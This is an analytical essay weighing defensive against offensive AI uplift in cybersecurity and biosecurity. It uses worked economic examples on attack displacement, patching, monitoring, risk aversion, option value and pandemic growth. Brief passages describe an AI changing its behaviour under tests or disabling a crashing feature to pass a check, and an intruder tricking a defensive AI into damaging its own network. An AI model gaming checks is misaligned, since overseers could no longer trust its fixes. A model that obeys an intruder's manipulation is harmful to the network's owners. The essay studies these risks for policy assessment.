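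Displacement also shrinks as protection spreads. If 950 of the 1,000 companies have the defense, gangs able to carry out 100 attacks can carry out only 50, and d falls to 47%. The European Union required all new cars to have an engine immobilizer, which stops a car from starting without its key. *The engine immobiliser* (2016) estimates that this cut car theft by 40%, even after counting thefts that moved to cars without one. A defense that software makers give to all their customers should therefore get a smaller discount for displacement than one that only a few companies buy, particularly if the organizations left out have little money for security.

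### What a study of protected organizations misses

A study that covers only protected organizations misses both the attacks that move to other targets and the benefits that spread to them. If 18% of the prevented attacks move elsewhere, as in Mexico, the study would overstate the total benefit by about a fifth. For hidden LoJack car trackers in American cities, it would have missed more than nine tenths of the benefit.

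Adding a comparison group can make the error worse. In Mexico, thefts of the protected Fords fell by 48%, while thefts of the same models in states without LoJack rose by 52%. A researcher who compared the two groups would have concluded that LoJack reduced thefts of the protected cars by 66%, counting the harm to the unprotected cars as an extra benefit to the protected ones. Gonzalez-Navarro avoided ordinary comparisons of this kind for that reason.

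The same problem could affect studies of AI defense. Mosk estimated that exploited flaws fell for firms with early access to Mythos Preview, relative to 26 other large firms. Some of that relative fall could be due to attacks moving to the 26. Independent researchers shifted their attention to other vendors' code, and attackers could have done the same. Mosk's figures are too uncertain to show whether attackers did.

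Displacement is hardest to detect when it spreads thinly over a large group. The 18% for Mexico covers only the Ford models that had LoJack in some states. For all other models in states without LoJack, the best estimate is 42 more thefts a year (standard error 49), and including them would raise d to 54%. For other models in the LoJack states, the best estimate is 298 fewer thefts (standard error 236), and including those as well would bring d to about −200%. Neither estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero, but both uncertainties are large compared with the 119 thefts the program prevented among protected cars.

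Gonzalez-Navarro also got similar results when treating the most distant states as unaffected. A study of AI defense may have no unaffected group, because attackers on the internet can reach every country. It could instead randomly choose some software products and give a defensive tool to all of their users, but not to users of the other products. An exploit for one product doesn't work on another, so the two groups would affect each other less than two groups of companies running the same software would.

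## Lasting advantages that AI can give defenders

Some defensive work is worth more than a test of an AI model would suggest. A developer who fixes a flaw in a widely used program doesn't have to fix it again, and one who switches to a safer programming language can prevent flaws that nobody has found yet.

### One fix for every user

In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, the security writer Bruce Schneier argues that AI tools for finding flaws are more valuable to defenders than to attackers, because a defender who patches a flaw can "deny it to attackers forever".

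The defender's advantage is that a fix lasts. A large number of users doesn't by itself favor defense, because an exploit also works on every user. Schneier notes that attackers can use one discovery against many targets, while fixing a flaw that several products share often requires all their vendors to cooperate.

Let k be the average number of attacking groups that would have found and used a flaw if a defender had not found it, and let s be the share of systems that get the fix in time. If each group would have done the same harm, one discovery by a defender prevents k × s times as much harm as one discovery by an attacker adds.

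Suppose each of ten groups has a 2% chance per year of finding a certain flaw, and the software will stay in use for ten years. Each group has about an 18% chance of finding the flaw in that time, so k is 1.8. If s is 81%, as the patching records suggested, the defender's discovery is worth about 1.5 attacker discoveries. If the software will be replaced in two years, the defender's discovery is worth only about a third of an attacker's.

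The calculation assumes that attacks go unnoticed. If the first group's attack leads defenders to the flaw, the other groups can't use it for long and k can't rise much above 1. A lasting fix is therefore most valuable against spies who could otherwise exploit a flaw quietly for years. The benefit also depends on software staying in use for a long time while remaining easy to update, and many old systems are hard to update.

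### Removing flaws before release

If a company removes a flaw before releasing a product, its customers don't have to install anything. Attackers usually can't search a commercial product before its release, so the company gets a new head start with every version. (Open-source projects often develop their code in public, so they get less of one.)

Suppose a new version of a program has 100 flaws, and each search with an AI model has a 50% chance of finding any given flaw. A company that searches three times before release and fixes what it finds leaves 12 or 13 flaws. An attacker who then searches once with the same model finds about six, instead of the 50 they would have found if the company hadn't searched. Because both sides use the same model, a test of its ability would not reveal this advantage.

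A better model may find flaws that a company's searches missed. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities* reports that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. An attacker with next year's model may have a similar advantage over a company that used this year's.

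AI also adds to the code that needs searching. Schneier writes that programs people create on demand with AI are generally full of vulnerabilities, partly because those people don't understand security. Hindustan Times' *The war between businesses and hackers enters a perilous new phase* quotes an analyst at Gartner, an IT consultancy, who says that firms are building more software than ever, which leaves them more exposed. If AI let the company in the example write four times as much equally flawed code, it would need five searches instead of three to keep the number of remaining flaws the same. Without any searches, it would release 400 flaws.

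### Ruling out whole kinds of flaw

Programs in older languages such as C can read or write outside the memory set aside for a piece of data, which may let an attacker steal secrets or take control. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent nearly all of these errors. TechRadar's *Patch window is officially dead as AI finds bugs faster than humans* notes that many of the bugs in Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview were memory errors of this kind. The article's author works for a company that sells protection against such errors.

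Google began switching to memory-safe languages for new Android code around 2019. Memory errors fell from about three quarters of Android's vulnerabilities that year to less than a fifth in 2025, mainly because of the change in how Google wrote new code. It left most of the old code in place.

AI could also make it affordable to rewrite old code in languages such as Rust. The new version has to behave like the old one, including in undocumented ways that other programs rely on. Programmers can still turn off some of Rust's checks. Even a perfect translation would keep a flaw such as a missing check on which employees may see a medical record, because programmers have to specify those rules in any language.

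Formal verification can rule out more. A programmer writes a precise specification of what a program should do, then proves mathematically that the program always does it. The developers of seL4, the small core of an operating system, completed such a proof in 2009. It took about 20 person-years for fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and at that rate a million lines would take at least 2,000 person-years.

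Formal verification is a good task for an unreliable AI, because a computer can check every proof. A model that fails 95 times out of 100 is still useful if the checker rejects the failures. Attackers can already tolerate frequent failure, and formal verification would let defenders tolerate it too. Lohn argues that if AI defenders can make more systems provably secure, even superhuman attackers will have fewer ways in.

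However, a proof doesn't protect against flaws in the specification itself. In *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World*, Schneier (2026) observes that people never state every exception when they set a goal. A hospital's specification might allow only logged-in patients to open medical records, but not limit them to their own. A program that showed every logged-in patient everyone's records would satisfy it. The seL4 proof also assumed that the hardware worked as described, so a processor fault could undermine it.

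### What automated repair has achieved

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a contest in automated software repair that ended in August 2025. The competing AI systems searched about 54 million lines of code in which the organizers had planted flaws. They found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws and produced patches for 11. In October 2025, Google DeepMind said its AI agent CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months, and that people had reviewed every fix. The agent had also added automatic memory checks to part of a widely used image library. These checks can stop a whole class of errors there.

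The cost of checking suspected flaws is also falling. Bloomberg Opinion's *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature* reports that a Microsoft tool took an average of 22 minutes and $3.60 to verify each suspected flaw in Linux's core code, though somebody would still have to write, test and distribute the fixes.

These efforts cover a small part of the world's software. Anthropic's public count gives some idea of how quickly open-source maintainers can patch flaws. Openwall (2026) reproduces the count for May 22, when maintainers had patched 97 of the 1,596 flaws reported to them, or 6%. By November 2 they had patched 12% of the flaws reported by then, but the number still waiting for a patch had grown from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

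Companies may be doing better with their own code. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that Anthropic's public record leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products. Bloomberg Opinion puts the program's total at more than 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, but doesn't say how many the partners fixed.

Judging whether the fixes are correct is harder. A patch can block the attack used to test it but leave another route to the same flaw. Volkswagen's engineers programmed cars to behave differently during emissions tests, and Schneier warns that an AI told only to pass such a test might do the same without recognizing it as cheating. Similarly, an AI told to stop a program from crashing could disable the feature that crashes.

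In Global Security Mag's *AI set to help cyber attackers more than defenders", UK official warns*, the president of a security company says that combining its testing tool with a coding agent cut critical vulnerabilities from ten to zero in four runs. This is one demonstration by the tool's seller. The evidence would be stronger if a different team tried to break the repaired program and users confirmed that it still worked.

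### Controlling and watching a network

Several of the nine defensive advantages Lohn lists come from owning the network. Defenders decide which machines can connect, what each user may do and which software to install. Large companies have experts to make these choices well, but most organizations don't. Lohn argues that widely available AI with expert-level skill would let every organization set up its defenses about as well as the best companies do. Small organizations might even become harder targets than large ones, since they have fewer points to attack.

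AI could also change a network during an attack, so that an intruder loses access just when they need it. But the intruder may trick the AI into damaging the network it is supposed to protect. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, also quoted by Global Security Mag, recommends approving certain low-risk, reversible actions in advance. Mistakes cost much less when they can be reversed. In the earlier office example, disconnecting a machine was worthwhile once about 5% of warnings were real. If the AI could undo a needless disconnection within a minute, reducing its cost from £50,000 to £500, that threshold would fall to 0.05%.

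Defenders can record almost everything that happens on their networks, but Lohn notes that they usually discard much of the data because people can't read it all. Suppose a company gets 10,000 alerts a day and its staff have time for 500. If an attack causes one alert, and staff recognize 90% of the real attacks they look at, they catch it 4.5% of the time. Now suppose an AI reads all 10,000 alerts, recognizes 80% of real attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless alerts. The staff then have about 100 alerts to check, and they catch the attack 72% of the time.

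The AI makes the company 16 times as likely to catch the attack, even though it would score worse than the staff on a test that gave both the same alerts. The gain would be smaller if attackers learned to disguise their activity. Lohn warns that AI systems are vulnerable to deceptive patterns, and that more capable systems have historically been harder to secure.

Defenders can also run larger models inside their own networks than intruders can. In Lohn's example, a defender can easily scan a gigabyte of software for vulnerabilities, but an intruder who scanned it on the victim's machine, or sent it elsewhere to be scanned, would risk detection. So even when both sides have the same model, the defender can make more use of it inside the network. This advantage doesn't apply to open-source code, which attackers can download and study on their own computers.

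Finally, defenders far outnumber attackers and can share what they learn. When one organization identifies a new attack, security products can automatically pass the details to others. Attackers' own computers also add to this shared knowledge, because other hackers, often working for governments, break into them and expose new techniques to the security software installed there.

### Recovering from an attack

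Defenders can also limit the damage an attack does. Lohn's examples include secure backups, manual controls and paper ballots. AI could help by searching thousands of possible failures for those an organization couldn't tolerate.

Suppose a ransomware attack stops a company's work for ten days, and AI helps it restore its systems in two. If harm is proportional to the length of the stoppage, each attack does 80% less harm. Even if the number of successful attacks doubled, total harm would fall by 60%. A test of how well the AI blocks attacks would not measure this benefit. But faster recovery doesn't reduce the harm from stolen secrets, because restoring systems doesn't make the stolen information secret again.

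AI can also make recovery harder. Lohn points out that an autonomous car without a steering wheel would be hard to return to manual control after an attack. A water company that automates its pumps may save money for years and only later discover that none of its staff can run them by hand.

### Schneier's case for defense

Well before today's models, Schneier (2018) argued in *Artificial Intelligence and the Attack/Defense Balance* that AI could help defense more than offense. He said attackers could use the speed and scale of computers, while defenders relied on slower people to reason and understand context. If computers took over that work, defense would gain more because people had been its weak point. Schneier called AI the most promising technology he had seen for bringing defense "up to par" with offense, which is a more modest claim than saying it would give defenders a lasting advantage.

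AI has since taken over much of the human work for both attackers and defenders. Attackers also lacked skilled people, and models can now write exploits for them. Defenders still need people to test updates, approve shutdowns and replace old equipment, so Schneier's argument is strongest if AI also relieves the shortage of people for these tasks.

Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan write in *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that AI will "eventually, probably" favor defense, especially in systems that are easy to patch and whose flaws are easy to verify, such as phones, browsers and major internet services. Cars, electrical transformers and old banking systems are harder to fix. There may be a few years of constant hacks before defenders gain the advantage. For systems that can't be patched, they recommend restrictive outer layers,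 such as a firewall that keeps an industrial controller off the open internet.

In May, Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (2026) expected AI-assisted defenders to have the advantage in the end, even though finding and exploiting a flaw seemed easier than finding and fixing one. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* was less positive about the program's early results, complaining that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic hadn't released enough data to explain why.

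Schneier gives no date for when defenders will come out ahead, so his forecast can't justify extra credit for a model released today. His optimism about software also doesn't extend to every system that AI could exploit. He expects AI to find loopholes in tax codes and other systems of rules. A software company can patch a flaw in days, but a legislature may take years to close a loophole, and lobbyists may persuade it not to.

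### The argument from adjustment

Defenders usually respond when attacks become cheaper. The economics blogger Maxwell Tabarrok argues that forecasts of disaster often project attackers' improvement while assuming that everyone else won't adapt. He compares them to predictions that scarce oil would cause economic collapse, which ignored the substitutes that high prices would encourage. In one of his examples, $10,000 worth of drones can destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier. The navy won't keep losing carriers if it can buy an effective defense for less than the carriers are worth.

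Suppose a company loses an average of £100,000 a year to attacks, and a defense costing £70,000 a year would prevent 60% of the losses. The defense would save only £60,000, so the company doesn't buy it. If attacks double, the defense would save £120,000, so the company buys it. The company then loses £80,000 a year and spends £70,000, for a total of £150,000. A forecast that ignored the company's response would have predicted £200,000.

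Losses from attacks have fallen below their original level, but the company is £50,000 a year worse off. An assessor who counted only losses from attacks would wrongly conclude that cheaper attacks had done the company no harm. Defenders would adjust even if the model did nothing to help them, so their adjustment lowers a, the harm from each unit of offensive uplift, and is not part of the model's defensive uplift.

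Tabarrok also argues from history that the offense-defense balance rarely changes much, and that anyone who predicts a radical change needs strong evidence. War deaths per capita swung widely between 1400 and 2013 but showed almost no long-run trend, despite enormous changes in weapons. Computing has become millions of times cheaper since the 1970s, yet cyberattacks have neither disappeared nor overwhelmed society.

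O'Keefe (2024), in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, replies that deaths in war don't measure the balance. Theory predicts more wars when attacking is easy, but longer ones when defending is easy, as in the First World War, so deaths could be high in either case. O'Keefe suggests looking at territory instead. Four countries now control about 30% of the world's land, far more than the four most powerful groups could have controlled 100,000 years ago.

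The worst wars have also become deadlier. In Tabarrok's data, no war before 1600 killed more than 100 out of every 100,000 people in the world, but several have in each century since. A reader of O'Keefe's essay offered another explanation, that wars now involve more of the world at once. The English Civil War devastated England but hardly changed the global death rate.

NDU Press (2021), the publisher of the US National Defense University, describes a "constantly shifting balance" in military history. The balance could shift this way even if deaths showed no trend, because armies adapt. Adapting can be expensive. Tabarrok says that the US military's cybersecurity budget grew by about 4% a year from 1980 to 2020, nearly a fivefold increase. Defenders may therefore have paid for some of the stability in cybersecurity.

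It is also unclear which balance is supposed to be stable. The Course Correct, a blog on catastrophic risk, argues that every pair of opponents has its own balance, and that improving one can worsen another. In its example, a country builds impassable walls against one neighbor. A second neighbor had never used its biological weapons because the disease might spread back across the border, but the walls make an attack safer for the second neighbor.

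The argument from adjustment is weakest when adjustment takes a long time. If the company in the example needed two years to install its defense, it would lose an extra £100,000 in each year. Some defenders wouldn't survive that long. O'Keefe, who is concerned with AI seizing power from humanity, notes that a conquered society gains nothing if the balance later returns to normal. Similarly, a small company that goes bankrupt after an attack gains nothing if every other company is well protected a year later.

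### When defense deserves more than equal credit

An assessor who wants to give defensive uplift more weight than offensive uplift needs evidence that defenders are getting these benefits. Assessors can already collect some of that evidence.

| Reason for extra credit | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|
| A fix stops several future attackers | More than 1.2 groups, on average, would have found and used each flaw, if 81% of systems get the fix in time |
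| Developers remove flaws before release | The same search tool finds fewer flaws in each new version, even as the amount of code grows |
| A safer language or a proof rules out a kind of flaw | That kind of flaw nearly disappears, other kinds don't increase, and outside experts have checked the specification |
| AI watches what people had no time to watch | Staff catch more simulated attacks on the live network, with a manageable number of false alarms |
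| AI speeds up recovery | Organizations restore their systems faster in unannounced drills, including when the AI itself is unavailable |

The 1.2 is 1 divided by 81%, and a slower rollout would raise it. If only half of all systems got the fix in time, a defender's discovery would have to stop at least two groups to be worth as much as an attacker's. Researchers could estimate the number of groups from how often separate teams find the same flaw, though they would also need to know how often attackers use the flaws they find.

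A browser maker that searches every version before release, writes new code in a memory-safe language and updates its users automatically could meet the first three conditions within a year or two. The owner of a power station with 20-year-old controllers probably can't meet any of them. The owner could still qualify for extra credit by using AI to monitor the controllers' connections and by practicing running the plant without the controllers.

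## Irreversible catastrophes and reversible losses

A company that loses a week's work to ransomware can usually make up for it, but nobody can undo a pandemic that has killed millions of people. This difference underlies another argument against symmetric crediting, that many small defensive gains can't offset even a slightly higher chance of a permanent catastrophe. The argument relies on several considerations. Such a catastrophe would be severe as well as permanent, and people might learn more about the risk by waiting. Past losses may be a poor guide to the worst ones, and the harm may fall on a few people while many share the benefits. An ordinary estimate of expected loss already includes some of these considerations.

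### What expected loss already includes

Expected loss is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a million deaths is an expected loss of 1,000 deaths. An assessor who then adds a penalty because a million deaths is a severe loss has counted the severity twice. Adding a penalty for permanence likewise counts duration twice. If a blackout costs £1 billion a day, three days cost £3 billion and three years cost about £1.1 trillion, so the larger figure already includes the extra duration. In the formula ΔH = aO − dD, severity and duration both belong in a, the harm that each unit of offensive uplift adds.

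This objection is right if the estimate is complete. A pandemic estimate that counts deaths and hospital bills but leaves out lasting damage to survivors and the economy is too low. The assessor should add the missing harm rather than multiply the total by an arbitrary factor for irreversibility.

Concentrated harm needs similar care. Suppose a model saves a million people £100 each and costs 1,000 people in one town £100,000 each. The gains and losses both total £100 million, but losing £100,000 can ruin a household, while few people would much miss £100. An assessor can allow for this by giving more weight to losses that leave people poor, but shouldn't then add another penalty for concentration. Society could also tax the winners to compensate the town, but it can't compensate people who have died. The argument about concentration applies better to an attack on one city than to a pandemic,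 which harms people almost everywhere.

### Equal expected loss with a larger tail

Suppose a country with an income of £3 trillion a year loses £10 billion a year to cyberattacks and faces no risk of a catastrophic one. Releasing an AI model would reduce these losses to £9 billion but add a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack costing £1 trillion. The expected loss is £10 billion a year either way. With the release, the country is £1 billion better off in 999 years out of 1,000 and loses a third of its income in the remaining year.

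An assessor who considers only expected loss has no reason to prefer either option. To show that the release is worse, the assessor needs another premise, such as risk aversion, a ruin threshold or the prospect of learning more.

Risk aversion here means that an extra pound is worth more to people when they are poorer. Economists often assume that its value is proportional to 1/C^η, where C is income and η measures the strength of risk aversion. If η is 2, halving income makes an extra pound four times as valuable. *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck, 2010) reports that research in macroeconomics and finance puts η between 1.5 and 4. The table shows how far the model would have to reduce ordinary losses to offset different catastrophes, each of which adds £1 billion a year to expected loss.

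| Added risk each year | Reduction needed if η = 1 | If η = 2 | If η = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 chance of losing £10 billion | £1.0 billion | £1.0 billion | £1.0 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 chance of losing £1 trillion | £1.2 billion | £1.5 billion | £1.9 billion |
| 1 in 2,700 chance of losing £2.7 trillion | £2.6 billion | £10 billion | £45 billion |

Risk aversion makes almost no difference to a £10 billion loss, which is 0.3% of the country's income, but it matters enormously when the country could lose 90% of its income. At η = 3, the model would have to prevent £45 billion of ordinary losses to offset the risk of catastrophe, and there are only £10 billion to prevent. The claim that small gains can't offset a catastrophe is then literally true, but only for losses on this scale.

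A ruin threshold is a level of loss from which a country can't recover. If the £1 trillion attack crossed it, the country would also lose its income in every later year. If we value that future at just 20 years' income, or £60 trillion, a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing it adds £60 billion a year to expected loss. In that case, the two options never had equal expected losses, because the assessor had greatly underestimated the attack's cost. Assuming a ruin threshold therefore mostly corrects the estimate of expected loss.

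A threshold also limits how far good years can make up for bad ones. A 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe each year amounts to about 9.5% over a century, and a country destroyed in one year can't benefit from savings in the next. Some release rules go further and block any release that carries a serious chance of catastrophe, whatever its benefits.

### Losses missing from the record

Expected loss is also hard to estimate when most of it comes from events that have never happened. Suppose attacks of a certain kind cost £1 million in a normal year, with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of one that costs £10 billion. The expected loss is about £11 million a year. But there is a 98% chance that a 20-year record contains no £10 billion attack. An estimate based on that record would be only £1 million a year, so the £10 million a year expected from the large attack can be added without double counting.

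The problem is worse when losses have a fat tail, meaning that the probability of extreme losses falls only slowly as their size grows. Pindyck compares two distributions for global warming, one thin-tailed and one fat-tailed, that both give about a 10% chance of more than 4.5°C. The chance of more than 20°C is about 1 in 22,000 with the thin tail and 1 in 60 with the fat one. Observations of moderate warming would do little to show which distribution is right.

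Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argues that experience alone can't settle the probability of extreme disasters, and that this uncertainty fattens the tail of the probability distribution. Under a standard assumption, the value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. Together these make the expected benefit of preventing a disaster infinite, which would justify spending almost everything on prevention. Weitzman avoids that result by assigning a very large but finite value to the survival of civilization, and the answer then depends heavily on that value.

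Pindyck replies that once the value of extra consumption has a limit, a fat tail doesn't always justify more caution. Suppose this value stops rising at 5°C of warming. With η = 2, his formulas give the average value of an extra unit of consumption, relative to its value without warming, as 10.4 under the thin-tailed distribution and 7.9 under the fat-tailed one. The thin-tailed distribution justifies more spending because it makes moderately bad outcomes more likely. If the value stops rising at 15°C instead, the figures are 13.0 and 17.0, and the fat-tailed distribution justifies more spending.

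The losses from an AI-assisted attack are also limited to the roughly eight billion people alive. But a one in a million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, and a one in a billion chance amounts to eight. Nobody has the experience to tell such small probabilities apart, so an assessor should report how the result changes across the plausible range of probabilities.

Defensive gains can also come from preventing rare catastrophes, rather than from many small benefits. Suppose natural pandemics kill an average of 100,000 people a year, mostly in rare outbreaks that each kill millions. A model that reduces those deaths by 10% saves an average of 10,000 lives a year. If it also adds a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of an attack that kills ten million, it causes the same number of deaths on average. Pindyck makes a related point about paying for protection. If people would give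 up 10% of national income to avoid each of 12 catastrophes, considered separately, avoiding all of them would take 120%. Extreme caution about one catastrophe can therefore leave fewer resources for preventing the others.

### The value of waiting to learn

Even without risk aversion, it can be better to delay a decision that can't be reversed. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (Henry, 1974) showed this for investments such as building on wild land. The extra value of waiting is called quasi-option value, which the OECD describes as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only when there is uncertainty, the decision can't be reversed and there is an opportunity to learn.

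Suppose a model would be used for ten years. It has a 90% chance of being safe and bringing benefits worth £1 billion a year, and a 10% chance of being dangerous and costing £9 billion a year. The expected benefit and loss are both £0.9 billion a year, so releasing the model immediately has an expected value of zero. But a year of testing might show whether it is dangerous.

| Decision | Expected net benefit |
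|---|---|
| Release permanently now | £0 |
| Wait a year without learning anything, then release permanently | £0 |
| Wait a year, learn whether the model is dangerous, and release it only if it is safe | £8.1 billion |
| Release now, learn the same thing within a year, and withdraw the model if it is dangerous | £8.1 billion |

Waiting gives up a year of benefits but avoids the £90 billion loss if the model is dangerous. A release that the developer can withdraw has the same expected value, because the first year's expected benefit and loss cancel. Both options are better than an immediate permanent release only because the developer can act on what it learns.

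A developer who cites this argument should therefore be able to say what the delay will reveal. Another year of safety tests might show whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen. But if the danger becomes apparent only when many people use the model, withholding it for a year reveals little. Giving access gradually, with monitoring and the power to withdraw it, may then reveal more.

The original result covers all-or-nothing decisions, such as whether to publish a model. It is less certain for decisions of degree, such as how many organizations to give access. Several economists found conditions under which expecting to learn more could favor a less cautious first step. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) argues that these exceptions are rarer than earlier work suggested and probably don't matter much in practice. It also distinguishes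 the irreversibility effect from risk aversion, so an assessor can count both without double-counting.

### The race between a pathogen and its countermeasures

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, argues that attackers have significant advantages in both biology and critical infrastructure. Attackers have the advantage in biology, it argues, because a pathogen copies itself and can spread before anyone develops a treatment. It adds that many viruses still have no cure.

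The number of people infected before protection arrives depends on how many times infections double:

N = N₀ × 2^(T/d)

where N₀ is the number already infected when doctors detect the outbreak, T is the time needed to develop, make and distribute a countermeasure, and d is the doubling time. The table assumes that N₀ is 100 and that nothing else slows the spread.

| Time until protection arrives | Infections if they double every 5 days | Infections if they double every 10 days |
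|---|---|---|
| 50 days | about 100,000 | about 3,200 |
| 100 days | about 100 million | about 100,000 |
| 200 days | nearly everyone | about 100 million |
| 330 days | nearly everyone | nearly everyone |

The last row is close to what happened with Covid-19. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Britain authorized the first fully tested vaccine on December 2, about 330 days later. Distribution took much longer. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, aims to have a new vaccine ready for authorization within 100 days. Even if it succeeds, manufacturers would have to produce billions of doses and health services would have to deliver them.

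Equal improvements can cancel in this formula. If an attacker uses AI to make infections double twice as fast and defenders use AI to halve T, the number infected stays the same. But defenders may find it hard to halve T, even with an excellent model. Moderna and US government scientists settled on the design of their Covid-19 vaccine two days after the virus's genetic sequence came out. US regulators authorized it 11 months later, so a model that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved two days. Trials and production took up most of the time, and a trial can't be much shorter than the time people need to develop immunity and researchers need to see whether the vaccine works.

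The table makes slower responses look less useful than they are, because people avoid one another during an epidemic. By the time Britain authorized the vaccine, Covid-19 had caused about 1.5 million confirmed deaths, but most of the world's population had not yet caught it. Defenders can also act before they have a vaccine. If each infected person would otherwise infect R others, measures that prevent more than 1 − 1/R of transmission make the outbreak shrink. That threshold is about two thirds for the original Covid-19 virus, with R of roughly 3, and about 93% for something as contagious as measles, with R around 15.

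Masks, clean air and isolation have a large advantage over treatments because they can work against a pathogen that nobody has identified. A hospital with good ventilation and a stock of masks has some protection on the first day of an outbreak. Earlier detection also helps. If infections double every five days, finding an outbreak ten days sooner means starting the response with a quarter as many cases. AI could help detect unusual infections, but people still have to collect the samples and buy the masks.

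The formula also assumes a successful attack, which may be the hardest part to achieve. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Aum Shinrikyo, the cult whose chemical attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 13 people and injured over 5,000. The cult had earlier released anthrax in Tokyo without killing anyone. Its failure shows that biological attacks aren't easy for everyone, but this offers little reassurance if AI can supply the skill the cult lacked. The argument that biology favors offense is strongest after a contagious pathogen has begun to spread, so an assessor still has to estimate how much the model raises the chance of an attack getting that far.

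### Cyber losses that would be permanent

Most cyber losses have been easier to recover from. Lohn writes that cyberattacks have typically been more of a nuisance than a disaster. Exceptions include NotPetya, malicious software that caused billions of dollars in losses in 2017. Most of the affected companies could still rebuild their systems, because they could replace the software without replacing the machines it ran on.

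Recovery can take longer when an attack destroys equipment. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how an attacker could make many digital thermostats switch on and off every few minutes, causing power surges that burn out electrical transformers. Large transformers can take years to replace, and the wait would depend heavily on how many were destroyed at once. If manufacturers can supply 100 replacements a year, a country that loses ten might wait about five weeks, while one that loses 500 would wait five years.

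Deaths are another kind of permanent loss. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that an attacker could tamper with the sensors at a water treatment plant so that staff don't notice a dangerous mixture. A cyberattack could also permanently destroy records if it reached every backup. Even a brief intrusion could contribute to a biological catastrophe if someone stole a method for making a pathogen. Recovery could fail if repairing each damaged system required another damaged system, for example if engineers needed the telephone network to restore the power grid, but the network had no power.

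An assessor shouldn't assume that future attacks will be as mild as past ones. Lohn points out that past attacks happened during relative peace between the main cyber powers, so capable attackers may have held back. Terrorists have had less reason to hold back but have lacked the skill. AI could make up for that lack, though Lohn adds that spreading attack tools may not help them much if defenders also have tools good enough to harden their systems.

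Hendrycks and colleagues argue that critical infrastructure favors offense because it is patched slowly, and they make an exception for frequently updated software such as Google's Chrome browser. They also cite the Strategic Defense Initiative, an American program to intercept nuclear missiles, as evidence that defenders may fail to reverse an attacker's advantage even after investing heavily.

According to Hendrycks and colleagues, who disagree, some opponents of restrictions say that AI's capabilities favor defense. Separately, Lohn finds that cybersecurity is too varied to say in general which side AI will help. Owners who can't patch a machine can often still disconnect it, but there is no equivalent step for a pathogen. The claim that AI favors attackers is therefore stronger for biology than for infrastructure in general. Within cybersecurity, it is strongest for unpatched equipment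 that must stay connected and is hard to replace.

### When withholding a defense is irreversible

Waiting can also cause permanent harm. If a developer withholds a model that would have helped build a defense, and another group attacks before the defense exists, releasing the model afterward won't bring back the victims. Environmental economists have studied a similar conflict. Pollution can cause permanent damage, but society also can't recover money spent preventing pollution that turns out to be harmless. Pommeret and Prieur's *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Design* notes that these two kinds of irreversibility pull policy in opposite directions.

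In the earlier example, waiting a year to test the model was worth £8.1 billion. Suppose another group might carry out an attack that causes £100 billion in damage, and that a defense built with the model during that year would have prevented it. If the chance of such an attack is 5%, its expected cost is £5 billion, and waiting is still better than a permanent release. If the chance is above 8.1%, the permanent release is better. An assessor who counts the value of waiting but not this expected cost will be too cautious.

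The reply depends on whether withholding the model delays defenders. A vaccine factory or a store of spare transformers takes years to build, so a lost year could matter. But if defenders lack money for the factory, withholding an AI model doesn't delay it. Defenders may also build the defense with an older model, or build it after another group acquires the means to attack but before that group is ready.

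A developer can also give the model to defenders first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) predicts that dangerous abilities will appear first in models from developers that spend heavily on computing power. By the time cheaper training lets other groups match those abilities, the leading developers will usually have better models to use in defense.

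Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model. This is a reason not to release a biology model to everyone in the hope that defenders will stay ahead, and instead to give early access to vaccine developers, who may need every available month.

### Releases that can't be undone

Whether a developer can withdraw a model is a separate question from whether the harm it causes can be reversed. Suppose an attacker uses a model that runs on the developer's servers to design a pathogen. The developer can block the attacker the next day, but the attacker still has the design. If criminals instead use a model whose weights are public for ransomware, every victim may recover, but the developer can't stop the criminals from using the model to attack others.

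The power to withdraw a model is most useful when early harm gives a warning. Suppose a model adds £1 billion a year in ransomware losses. If its developer withdraws it after three months, the added losses are £250 million, compared with £5 billion if criminals can keep using it for five years. With a pandemic, the first clear evidence of danger may be the pandemic itself. In that case, withdrawal helps only if the developer notices suspicious requests beforehand, so an assessor should check how good the monitoring is as well as whether the developer can switch the model off.

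Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, lets people run copies that the developer can't monitor or recall. Pilz and colleagues call this irreversible proliferation. In June 2026 Anthropic could shut off its Mythos and Fable models for everyone, but Moonshot AI can't do the same with copies of Kimi K3 that people have already downloaded. Someone could also steal the weights of a model that the developer keeps on its own servers, so a developer that relies on being able to withdraw a model has to protect its weights.

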